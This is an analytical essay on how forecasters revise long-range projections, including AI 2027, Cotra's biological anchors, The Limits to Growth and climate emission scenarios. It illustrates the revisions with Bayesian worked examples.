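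Nobody can properly run this test on the AI 2027 forecasters. They mostly published medians, the milestones changed, and since August 2026 their forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Three people forecasting three milestones also do not provide nine independent paths, because their forecasts share so much evidence. Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later and then came most of the way back, which resembles the invented path. But some of the movement in 2025 came from fixing errors in a model. A forecaster who fixes a bug is right to revise the forecast, yet the test counts that revision as excess movement because it assumes no bugs.

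### Right, but early

Philip Tetlock studied 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked some of them to say in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if their main rivals' view was correct. Together with their confidence in their own view, these answers determine how much Bayes' rule requires them to revise that confidence once they know the outcome.

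Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed lowered their confidence too little, especially the hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Experts whose predictions succeeded were much more willing to raise their confidence. For example, suppose an expert is 80% confident in a view that gave the actual outcome a 20% chance, while the rival view gave it 60%. The odds on the expert's view should fall from 4:1 to 1.33:1, which means 57% confidence. An expert who stops at 75% has made less than a quarter of the required change.

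Those who had been wrong gave reasons why the failure did not count. Tetlock sorted these reasons into seven kinds:

- The conditions for the prediction never held.
- A shock from outside upset it.
- It nearly came true.
- It will still come true, only later.
- Nobody can predict politics anyway.
- It was the safer mistake to make.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded.

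Any of these reasons can be true, but experts used them almost entirely to explain failures and seldom asked whether a success had been a near miss. Tetlock also found that experts remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they had given, so they had less to explain.

"Right, but early" is the excuse that suits a dated AI scenario best, and it should still have a cost. Suppose a reader gives a core claim a 60% chance. If it is true, a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and if it is false, a 5% chance. If the milestone has not arrived by then, the odds on the claim change from 1.5 to:

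1.5 × 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79

The probability falls from 60% to 44%. The claim could easily be right but early, yet a reader who moves the date and stays at 60% has ignored part of the evidence.

AI 2027's authors did better than most of Tetlock's experts in one respect, since they moved their dates by years in 2025 and published the changes. It is harder to tell whether they also lowered their confidence in the core claim. AI Futures Project said in January 2026 that its authors still believed AGI would be built eventually and might be built soon, but that statement fits almost any date.

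### When people underreact and overreact

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Cade Massey and George Wu, 2005) tested how well people detect change. Participants watched someone draw balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before any draw, the source could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Participants knew the probability of a switch and the mix of colours in each bin. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

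The researchers varied how stable the process was, with switching probabilities from 2% to 20% per draw. They also varied how informative each ball was, from a 60–40 mix to a 90–10 mix. These two facts should make an enormous difference. Suppose a participant is sure that no switch has happened so far, and then sees a blue ball. The correct probability of a switch is:

| Chance of a switch | Mix of colours | Correct probability after a blue ball |
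|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60–40 | 3% |
| 20% | 90–10 | 69% |

Participants focused mostly on the balls and too little on the process that produced them. An answer of 30% in both cases would be ten times the correct answer for the stable process with noisy signals, and less than half the correct answer for the unstable process with clear signals. In all three of their experiments, Massey and Wu found that people overreacted most often when change was rare and signals were noisy, and underreacted most often when change was frequent and signals were clear.

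METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was noisy, with a wide range and a guess about AI's share. If the pace of AI progress seldom changes, the experiments suggest that readers will overreact to such a report. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, the pace should keep changing, and underreaction becomes the greater danger. People who disagree about the core claim will therefore also disagree about which error to guard against. The experiments, which used balls in a bin, also differ greatly from reading a technical report, since nobody knows the true chance that AI progress changes speed.

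In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied a four-year tournament in which volunteers made more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled ones tended to repeat their original forecast, or to revise rarely but by large amounts.

The small-step forecasters owed their advantage to better first forecasts, and someone who starts near the truth needs only small revisions, so their record doesn't show that small steps cause accuracy. The frequent revisers looked at more information and improved over time, so frequent revision may be the more useful habit to copy. The tournament's questions were also resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from the results, whereas forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive have not yet been resolved.

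In April 2026, AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, but its revisions were still large. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved about three years in less than three months. By the tournament's standard, this looks like poor forecasting, unless the evidence was as strong as the group thinks.

### Forecasters on their own errors

In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt reported that he had previously expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. Then several new models in a row exceeded his expectations, and he saw AIs complete software projects that would take a person months or years. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

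His clearest mistake concerned software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AIs' time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By his new estimate it was about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times plausible. He had not appreciated that easy checking both lets companies train AIs more effectively on such tasks and lets an AI that can write its own tests keep correcting its work until they pass.

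He limited what he inferred from the surprise. In his post for Redwood Research, he notes that such tasks make up little of AI research, and that AIs' judgement was still poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities. In his experiments, AIs often set poor priorities or stopped before finishing the work. He doubled his probability of full automation by 2028, which is a large revision by tournament standards, but he still considered it less likely than not.

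The revision may still have been too small. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, well below METR's estimate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He also wished Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps so that readers could revise gradually.

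Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to reconsider even sooner. In mid-January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon, at 50% success, any AI would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. Within two months METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the best earlier model. One more doubling would reach her median, and ten months of the year remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". However, METR's 95% interval for the new horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she was responding to more than this one measurement.

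Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reports the same error more widely in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records on world events did worst, along with the general public. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

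These accounts are not a fair sample of forecasting errors. People write about their mistakes when events have just surprised them, so after a year of fast progress, forecasters admit they were too cautious. In August 2025, Greenblatt was explaining why very fast progress had not come. In a podcast recorded in January 2026, Wiblin (2026) describes how new reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, before opinion shifted to even later dates than before. Within a few months, opinion had reversed again. Predicting dates that are too late on average is also different from underreacting to news, because a forecaster can start with dates that are too late and then respond correctly to each new result.

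### Was the November revision too large?

METR's report drew strong reactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry". It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster or an overthrown government within six months. According to the magazine, most people who worry about such events still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

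The AI 2027 forecasters defend their revision by pointing out how unexpected the finding was, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model. Their forecasts also moved closer together after the surprise. In August, their medians for the Automated Coder were up to 26 months apart. In November, they all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in the same year. Strong shared evidence should make forecasts converge, but they would also converge if the forecasters were following their colleagues.

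Mowshowitz thinks the revision was late. He made only small changes after METR's report, because it matched what the companies had been saying. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In his view, anyone who made a major revision in November was probably right to, but had made a mistake earlier.

Whether he is right depends on how reliable a company's claims about itself are. Suppose two readers each give a large acceleration a 20% chance. One trusts METR but thinks Anthropic would probably claim an acceleration whether or not there was one. The other trusts Anthropic, and so learns less from METR, which got its data from Anthropic.

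| Evidence | Reader who trusts METR | Reader who trusts Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before either report | 20% | 20% |
| Anthropic's claim | 27% (likelihood ratio 1.5) | 60% (likelihood ratio 6) |
| METR's report | 75% (likelihood ratio 8) | 75% (likelihood ratio 2) |

Both readers follow Bayes' rule and reach the same conclusion, but only the first revises sharply in November. The first reader's caution was reasonable, because an AI company can gain from appearing to progress quickly. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and a reader who knew how Anthropic usually reported its progress might have trusted the company sooner.

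Tadepalli, by contrast, complains that people revised too quickly. He took back part of his own first reaction within three weeks of the report. He suspects that people overstate their productivity because of how they phrase it. Someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same. He noticed that he was tempted to overstate his own productivity too. With AI, he reviewed METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, and he could have reported a fivefold speedup even though it didn't apply to the rest of his work.

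He also calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters respond strongly to evidence of fast progress and weakly to evidence of slow progress, the direction of their next revision is predictable, which it would not be if they were rational. Evidence of slow progress also appeared that month, including the company data on real research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Google DeepMind's recovery had also surprised Tadepalli, who had counted the company out. A forecaster who saw both METR's report and this evidence could still have moved to earlier dates, but should have moved less than they would have on METR's report alone.

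The right size of the revision also differs from one claim to another. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, revised strongly towards early automation of AI research because AI seemed both closer to it and moving towards it faster than he had thought. He revised only moderately on whether that automation would then cause an intelligence explosion. METR's findings bear less directly on that question, which depends on whether AI's improvements to itself can keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power.

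Mowshowitz and Tadepalli could therefore both be right. Forecasters may have waited too long to move up their predicted dates for the automation of AI research, and then moved up their dates for general superintelligence by more than the evidence supports. Mowshowitz himself thinks that some people moved their dates too far in November, and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

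## How have older long-range projections been revised?

Nobody can yet check the forecasts that followed METR's report on Anthropic, but some older projections can be compared with between five and fifty years of outcomes. Their authors and critics have since refitted models, replaced inputs and corrected growth rates. It is surprisingly hard to show that any of these changes improved later predictions.

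### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study of what happens if the economy keeps growing on a planet with finite resources. The team built a simulation called World3, in which population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. In its best-known run, the "standard run", industry uses up the easiest resources first. Extracting the rest takes ever more machinery, which leaves too little investment to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, and food production follows because modern farms depend on industry. Population falls last. According to the website Resilience, output starts to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

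For most of the past fifty years, researchers could therefore check only the growth that comes before the collapse. In 2008 Graham Turner compared three of the study's runs with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and four runs. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade. Pollution causes a collapse in one of these, while rapid technological progress softens the decline in the other. The run with the smallest declines fitted worst, but Herrington reports that the differences between runs were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

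The main objection to such comparisons is that the runs' curves stay close together until about now, because the runs share most of their equations and all show decades of growth. Suppose a reader thought the collapse and the softer decline equally likely, and the half century of data were 1.2 times as probable under the collapse. The reader's probability of a collapse would rise from 50% to only about 55%.

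The cause of collapse in the best-fitting run also changed. In the standard run, the cause is scarce resources. Herrington's pollution run assumes twice the resources, so growth continues for longer and pollution becomes the limit. Turner did not test that run in 2008, so its good fit doesn't show that the world had moved from one path to the other. Assuming more resources may well be correct, but expecting a collapse from whichever cause fits best makes the prediction harder to refute.

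Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitting the 2005 version of the model by repeatedly searching for parameter values that matched real data better. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution has its effects, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. In the refitted model, most quantities peak higher and a few years later, but the simulation still shows overshoot and collapse in the coming decade.

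The search was designed to find a better fit to past data, so that fit is not evidence that the new run predicts better. The search also left the model's equations unchanged, so it could not test whether the feedback that causes the collapse is realistic. Only later data can test that. *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a post on the blog The Seneca Effect, points out that the recalibrated run implied a significant slump in the world economy by 2025. It compares the run's industrial output curve with motor vehicle production, and the newest production figures do not follow the curve. The recalibrated model did badly on this test, though the test is weak because it covers only one product.

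The quantities that cause the collapse in World3 are the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, who had recalibrated the model earlier, note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that available data do not allow an easy check of its assumptions about non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. A model can match data on population and output for decades while its figure for remaining resources is badly wrong.

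### The high-emission climate scenario

Climate models need an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions to project future warming. For years the highest standard path was RCP8.5, and then its successor, SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 began as a high-end case, but many studies treated it as the likely result of no new climate policy. In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this "business as usual" label was misleading, because emissions were no longer likely to rise that high.

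Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the actual total, and argued that it was still a useful guide through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match through mid-century depended on assuming high emissions from land use, while forecasts of fossil-fuel emissions were well below those in RCP8.5.

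The total is a sensible thing to compare, since warming depends mainly on all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. But it reacts slowly to a change of direction. Take a scenario in which emissions grow by 2% a year, and suppose that real emissions do the same for ten years and then stop growing:

| Time since the start | Real total compared with the scenario | Real yearly emissions compared with the scenario |
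|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Equal | Equal |
| 15 years | 2% lower | 9% lower |
| 80 years | Far lower | 75% lower |

After 15 years, the scenario matched the total to within about 2%, but it was already on the wrong path for the rest of the century, which matters more for 2100.

The group that designs the standard climate scenarios has since dropped the old high end of the emissions range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. In their new high-emissions scenario, governments roll back present policies and the growth of renewable energy slows substantially. They aimed for emissions "as high as plausible", and the scenario's emissions in 2100 are about a third above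 today's level.

They also revised the low end, where many of the old paths no longer matched what had happened in the 2020s. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, the organisation of the economic modellers involved, reports a preliminary estimate that even the lowest new path no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). He ignored the revision to the low end and treated a high-end case as a forecast.

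Others think the designers did not go far enough. *The apocalypse machine rolls on* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who found the rise in emissions in a draft of the new high scenario "hard to justify". It also objects that an older scenario, with 7 watts per square metre of extra heating, assumed almost 13 billion people by 2100 and five times as much coal use.

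It will be difficult to say who was right, because Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, describe plausibility as a subjective judgement, and expect the scenarios to differ little until 2030. The new set already improves on the previous one by starting from emissions in 2023. The previous set started from data for 2015, and the climate simulations were not finished until about 2020, when five years of the projected period had already passed.

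### Replacing an input and keeping the model

Researchers could drop SSP5-8.5 without dropping any climate physics because the projection has two stages. Economic models first turn assumptions about population, technology and policy into emissions. Climate models then turn the emissions into warming. A rough version of the second stage is:

further warming ≈ k × future carbon dioxide emissions

In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted causes about 0.45°C of warming. If projected emissions by 2100 are revised from 7,000 billion tonnes to 4,000 billion, further warming falls from about 3.2°C to 1.8°C. The estimate of warming per tonne stays the same, because it is based on physics and past warming rather than guesses about future coal use.

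The value of k is still uncertain. At 0.63, the top of the panel's likely range, the new path gives 2.5°C of further warming, so the revised high end is less reassuring than it sounds. According to IAMC, total warming under the new high scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

The new design is also a harder test of the climate models. The designers used to supply the carbon dioxide concentration for each year. In most of the new simulations they supply emissions, and the climate model calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. When modellers simulate the past this way, the calculated concentration can drift from the observed one. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask them to report the drift instead of correcting it.

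The two stages stay separate only because the designers assume that climate change does no damage to the economy. They assume this partly because other researchers will use the results to estimate the damage, and would otherwise count it twice. They concede that the assumption matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

World3 can't be separated this way because its population, output and pollution all depend on each other, so nobody can replace the path for pollution and leave the rest alone. The AI Futures Model is partly separable. A forecaster can give it a new projection of computing power without changing its equations. But the forecast is about AI's effect on AI research, so a forecaster can't leave out that feedback, and there is far less independent evidence for its strength than for k.

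### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

An error in one input can also ruin a forecast that is otherwise sound. Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* in 2020 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. She explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that "transformative" AI would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling it every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report's main results were a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

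Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. To estimate the amount, she used the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computing can produce general intelligence. Nobody knows how much computing "trained" the brain, so, as Epoch AI explains, she considered six possible answers, which she called biological anchors. One of them counts all the computing done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then weighted and combined these anchors. To estimate the date, she projected spending, the price of computing, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

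With a constant growth rate, the calculation is short:

years = log(computing needed / computing available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Growth here means growth in effective compute, which includes better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude. It finds that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* checks a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 and finds an even larger gap. Davidson assumed 2.5-fold growth, but the observed growth was about 12-fold. The table starts from 2020 and ignores the limits on spending that Cotra included.

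| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 years | 2031 |

Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she foresaw much of the boom in data centres. She made a large error on algorithms, assuming they would improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. Correcting only this error would raise the growth factor from 3.6 to about 8.3 and bring the projected arrival forward to 2033.

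Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on an AI that doesn't exist yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error, and the rest came from the evidence itself. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard new tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

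She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time, although his main complaint was that the model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. Using a range for algorithmic progress would probably have raised the probability the model gave to early dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a probability of under 10% to dates as early as the 2026 consensus.

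In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, given more weight to the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that she listed about five changes, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

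She revised her forecast in what now looks like the right direction but left its worst input largely unchanged. This can happen when a forecaster notices that results are arriving early and changes whichever assumptions seem doubtful. The new date is more accurate for a while, but results can start arriving earlier than forecast again because the assumed growth rate is still too low.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes that algorithms were the main problem. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power general intelligence needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo praised her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. Astral Codex Ten replies in effect that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

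The arithmetic partly supports Astral Codex Ten. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about two years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by one year at 10.7-fold. A million-fold error moves it by about six years at the faster rate. But some of the anchors differ by more than that, and nobody will know which was closest until someone builds transformative AI. The algorithmic error looks decisive partly because researchers can already measure it.

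The corrected model is similarly hard to judge. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 instead of about 2040. Astral Codex Ten notes that this agrees with current opinion, but current opinion is based on much the same recent growth in computing and algorithms, so the agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. The correction has clearly improved the model's description of 2020 to 2025, but whether it has improved the prediction won't be clear until around 2030.

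### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which drew on Cotra's work, covered only five years, so the dates for nearly all of its predictions have passed. Collier (2026) reviewed the scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and they found many successes and some clear failures besides its dates for export controls and the game Diplomacy.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
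|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models, and an easing chip shortage | Companies trained some bigger models, and the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Progress comes from letting models work for longer before they answer | Reasoning models and agents did this |
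| 2026 | Useful AI assistants, and hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | Assistants arrived, and Kokotajlo puts the number of users in the billions |
| 2026 | Rival political groups have separate internets with their own AI censorship and propaganda | This did not happen |

Kokotajlo expected chip factories to open sooner than they did and AI to help more with chip design than it did. He is less sure why the flood of propaganda never came. He suggests that technology companies became less openly partisan after 2021, and that some of the influence may have gone unnoticed. The second explanation would be hard to refute, and he concedes that he was probably wrong overall.

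The story also got some results right for the wrong reasons. In it, AI agents develop from language models that learn to play games, especially Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, had little to do with the agents of 2025, which companies trained on mathematics, coding and web research. Cicero also played as well as people only when they did not know it was an AI. Someone who graded only the prediction "good agents in 2025" would give the story full marks and miss that its explanation was wrong.

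Kokotajlo's scenario badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He wrote that between 2020 and 2025, better algorithms would cut the computing needed to train a giant model tenfold, which he thought was somewhat faster than Cotra's forecast. At the threefold yearly improvement given in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, the reduction would be 243-fold over those five years. His description of what AI could do in 2025 was still roughly right, either because it didn't depend much on that number or because another error offset it. In both cases, the accuracy of the description is weak evidence that the numbers behind it were right.

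Kokotajlo also revised one prediction before the period his story covers had ended. In 2021 he predicted that companies would train chatbots to deny having feelings, but that dissatisfied users would push the companies towards more interesting answers. In October 2023 he reversed this, because he thought a few large companies would control the best models and could resist the pressure. By 2026 the companies were trying different approaches, and Anthropic had published a constitution that sets out the character it wants its AI to have. Kokotajlo now calls the original prediction partly right, though he thinks he put too much weight on market forces. The revision therefore seems to have made the forecast less accurate, even though the reasoning for it was sound.

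AI 2027 used the same method as the earlier scenario but included more numbers, which made it easier to grade. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted, so the added numbers did not obviously make it more accurate.

### From five years of trends to a takeoff

Collier finds AI 2027 implausible in places, especially in its second half, and asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 story should change her mind. He answered, "certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 covers fewer years, which makes forecasting easier, but it has to predict more changes in the technology. The 2021 story goes from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. Kokotajlo says he found these steps by asking what people would obviously do next with what they had. AI 2027 adds huge numbers of cooperating agents, models that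 keep learning while in use, new designs for AI systems, and an intelligence explosion.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly five years of accurate predictions can support a forecast of AI takeoff. In the example, a reader in 2021 considers three possibilities and judges how likely each is to produce a record like the one that followed.

| Possibility | Probability in 2021 | Chance of the record | Probability in 2026 |
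|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Progress continues on trend, with no takeoff | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Progress continues on trend, then takes off | 20% | 60% | 30% |

The probability of a takeoff rises from 20% to 30% because the record makes a stall much less likely, but a takeoff is still half as likely as continued growth without one. People who doubted a takeoff because they expected AI to stall should therefore change their minds considerably, while those who expected steady progress but doubted that AI could speed up its own development should hardly change theirs at all.

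The record is also evidence about Kokotajlo's judgement, which gives the second reader some reason to adjust their view. In 2021 he foresaw more than most people did, and Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, admits that people like her have done worse at predicting AI. But the 2021 story didn't test his ability to estimate how strongly AI will accelerate research, which is a different skill from working out the next step for an existing technology. The story ends in 2026, when AI has not yet visibly affected economic growth. Kokotajlo started a chapter on 2027, in which AIs take over, but never finished it.

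## Can the later part of a scenario be judged before it happens?

Readers can judge the later part of a scenario in advance only if it makes some early event much more likely than rival views do. Most of AI 2027's early claims don't meet this condition, because benchmark scores and data centres would probably have grown whether or not a takeoff is coming. Similarly, every run of *The Limits to Growth* showed decades of growth.

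### How much early hits can show

Suppose that a reader thinks an indicator has a 0.7 chance of appearing if one scenario is right and a 0.6 chance if its rival is. Ten such indicators all appear. If they are independent, the evidence favours the first scenario by:

(0.7 / 0.6)^10 ≈ 4.7

A single indicator with chances of 0.6 and 0.1 would favour it by 6 to 1.

Ten hits out of ten would also be a lucky result. If the first scenario is right, the typical record is seven hits and three misses, and each miss favours the rival:

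(0.7 / 0.6)^7 × (0.3 / 0.4)^3 ≈ 1.24

A typical record therefore barely changes the reader's beliefs. If we measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, about 35 of these weak indicators provide as much evidence on average as the single strong one.

Correlation weakens the evidence further. If one better training method raises scores on ten benchmarks at once, the ten hits may provide little more evidence than one, and the ratio could be as low as 1.17. If the hits form two independent groups of five, and the indicators in each group always appear together, the ratio is 1.36.

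### AI 2027 and its best-known rival

In the same month as AI 2027, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that a new ability affects society only after companies build it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model can't remove all of these delays. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

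Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't require AI progress to stall. They write that a disappointing model such as GPT-5 should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. By Bayes' rule, they are closer to right about breakthroughs than about disappointing models. Suppose that fast progress has a 0.9 chance if AI 2027 is right and a 0.6 chance if their view is. Fast progress then favours AI 2027 by only 1.5 to 1, but slow progress favours their view by 4 to 1, because AI 2027 depends on fast progress and their view only allows for it.

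Later in 2025, both groups of authors wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues report that some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as top humans but faster and cheaper.

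| Topic | What both groups expected | Where they parted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How closely test scores track usefulness in real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | AI 2027's authors expected a fix within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer |
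| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | AI 2027's authors thought it more likely than not within a decade |
| AI doing AI research | Partial automation speeds up research, but not dramatically | Whether full automation causes an explosion or runs into other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |

The authors named the development and deployment of strong AGI within the decade as the one outcome that would count decisively against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The pair have also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both events would come late in the scenario. The two groups wrote only that new metrics would be valuable for providing earlier evidence, and that they were working on some.

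The near-term agreement has weakened since then. In November 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while Narayanan and Kapoor had expected 2027 to look much like 2025. If the first view gives AGI a 50% chance and the second gives it 2%, its arrival before 2028 would favour the first view by 25 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 2 to 1. A year earlier, neither group expected AGI that soon, so its absence would have been weak evidence for either view. The AI 2027 forecasters also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, so a long pause in development would make this test much less informative.

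### Why each side can explain the same evidence

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for people from AI companies, government and research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to superhuman AI or slower progress that levels off. People on each side could explain why evidence against their view would prove temporary.

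Models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, for example, which someone who expected slow progress could see as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools instead, and predict a sudden improvement once the tools got better. Rapid automation of research tasks was just as ambiguous, because the tasks that AI automates first may be unusually easy to specify and check.

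Toner and colleagues describe several ways in which the automation of AI research could develop. In an explosion, AI overcomes each remaining bottleneck and people drop out of the process. In a second case, named after Amdahl's law in computing, AI speeds up some activities but the rest hold back the whole. In the "expanding pie" case, research may go very fast, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Their descriptions imply different answers to three questions:

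| Observation | Explosion | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most coding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research keeps speeding up long afterwards | Yes | No | Possibly |
| People keep finding new research work that AI can't do | No | They keep doing the old work | Yes |

The takeover of coding is the easiest of these to observe, but it doesn't distinguish between the three cases. The other two observations do, but they take longer to make. Toner and colleagues identify the same difficulty in their ladder of research skills, which starts with engineering and moves up through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. Data on the top rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next, which gives some warning unless the top rung is a different kind of obstacle from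 the others.

Tadepalli doubts the further step from automated research to AI that is good at everything. An early sign of that step would be AI needing less data to learn new tasks as AI research becomes more automated, which Toner and colleagues recommend measuring.

### Working back from Anthropic's forecast

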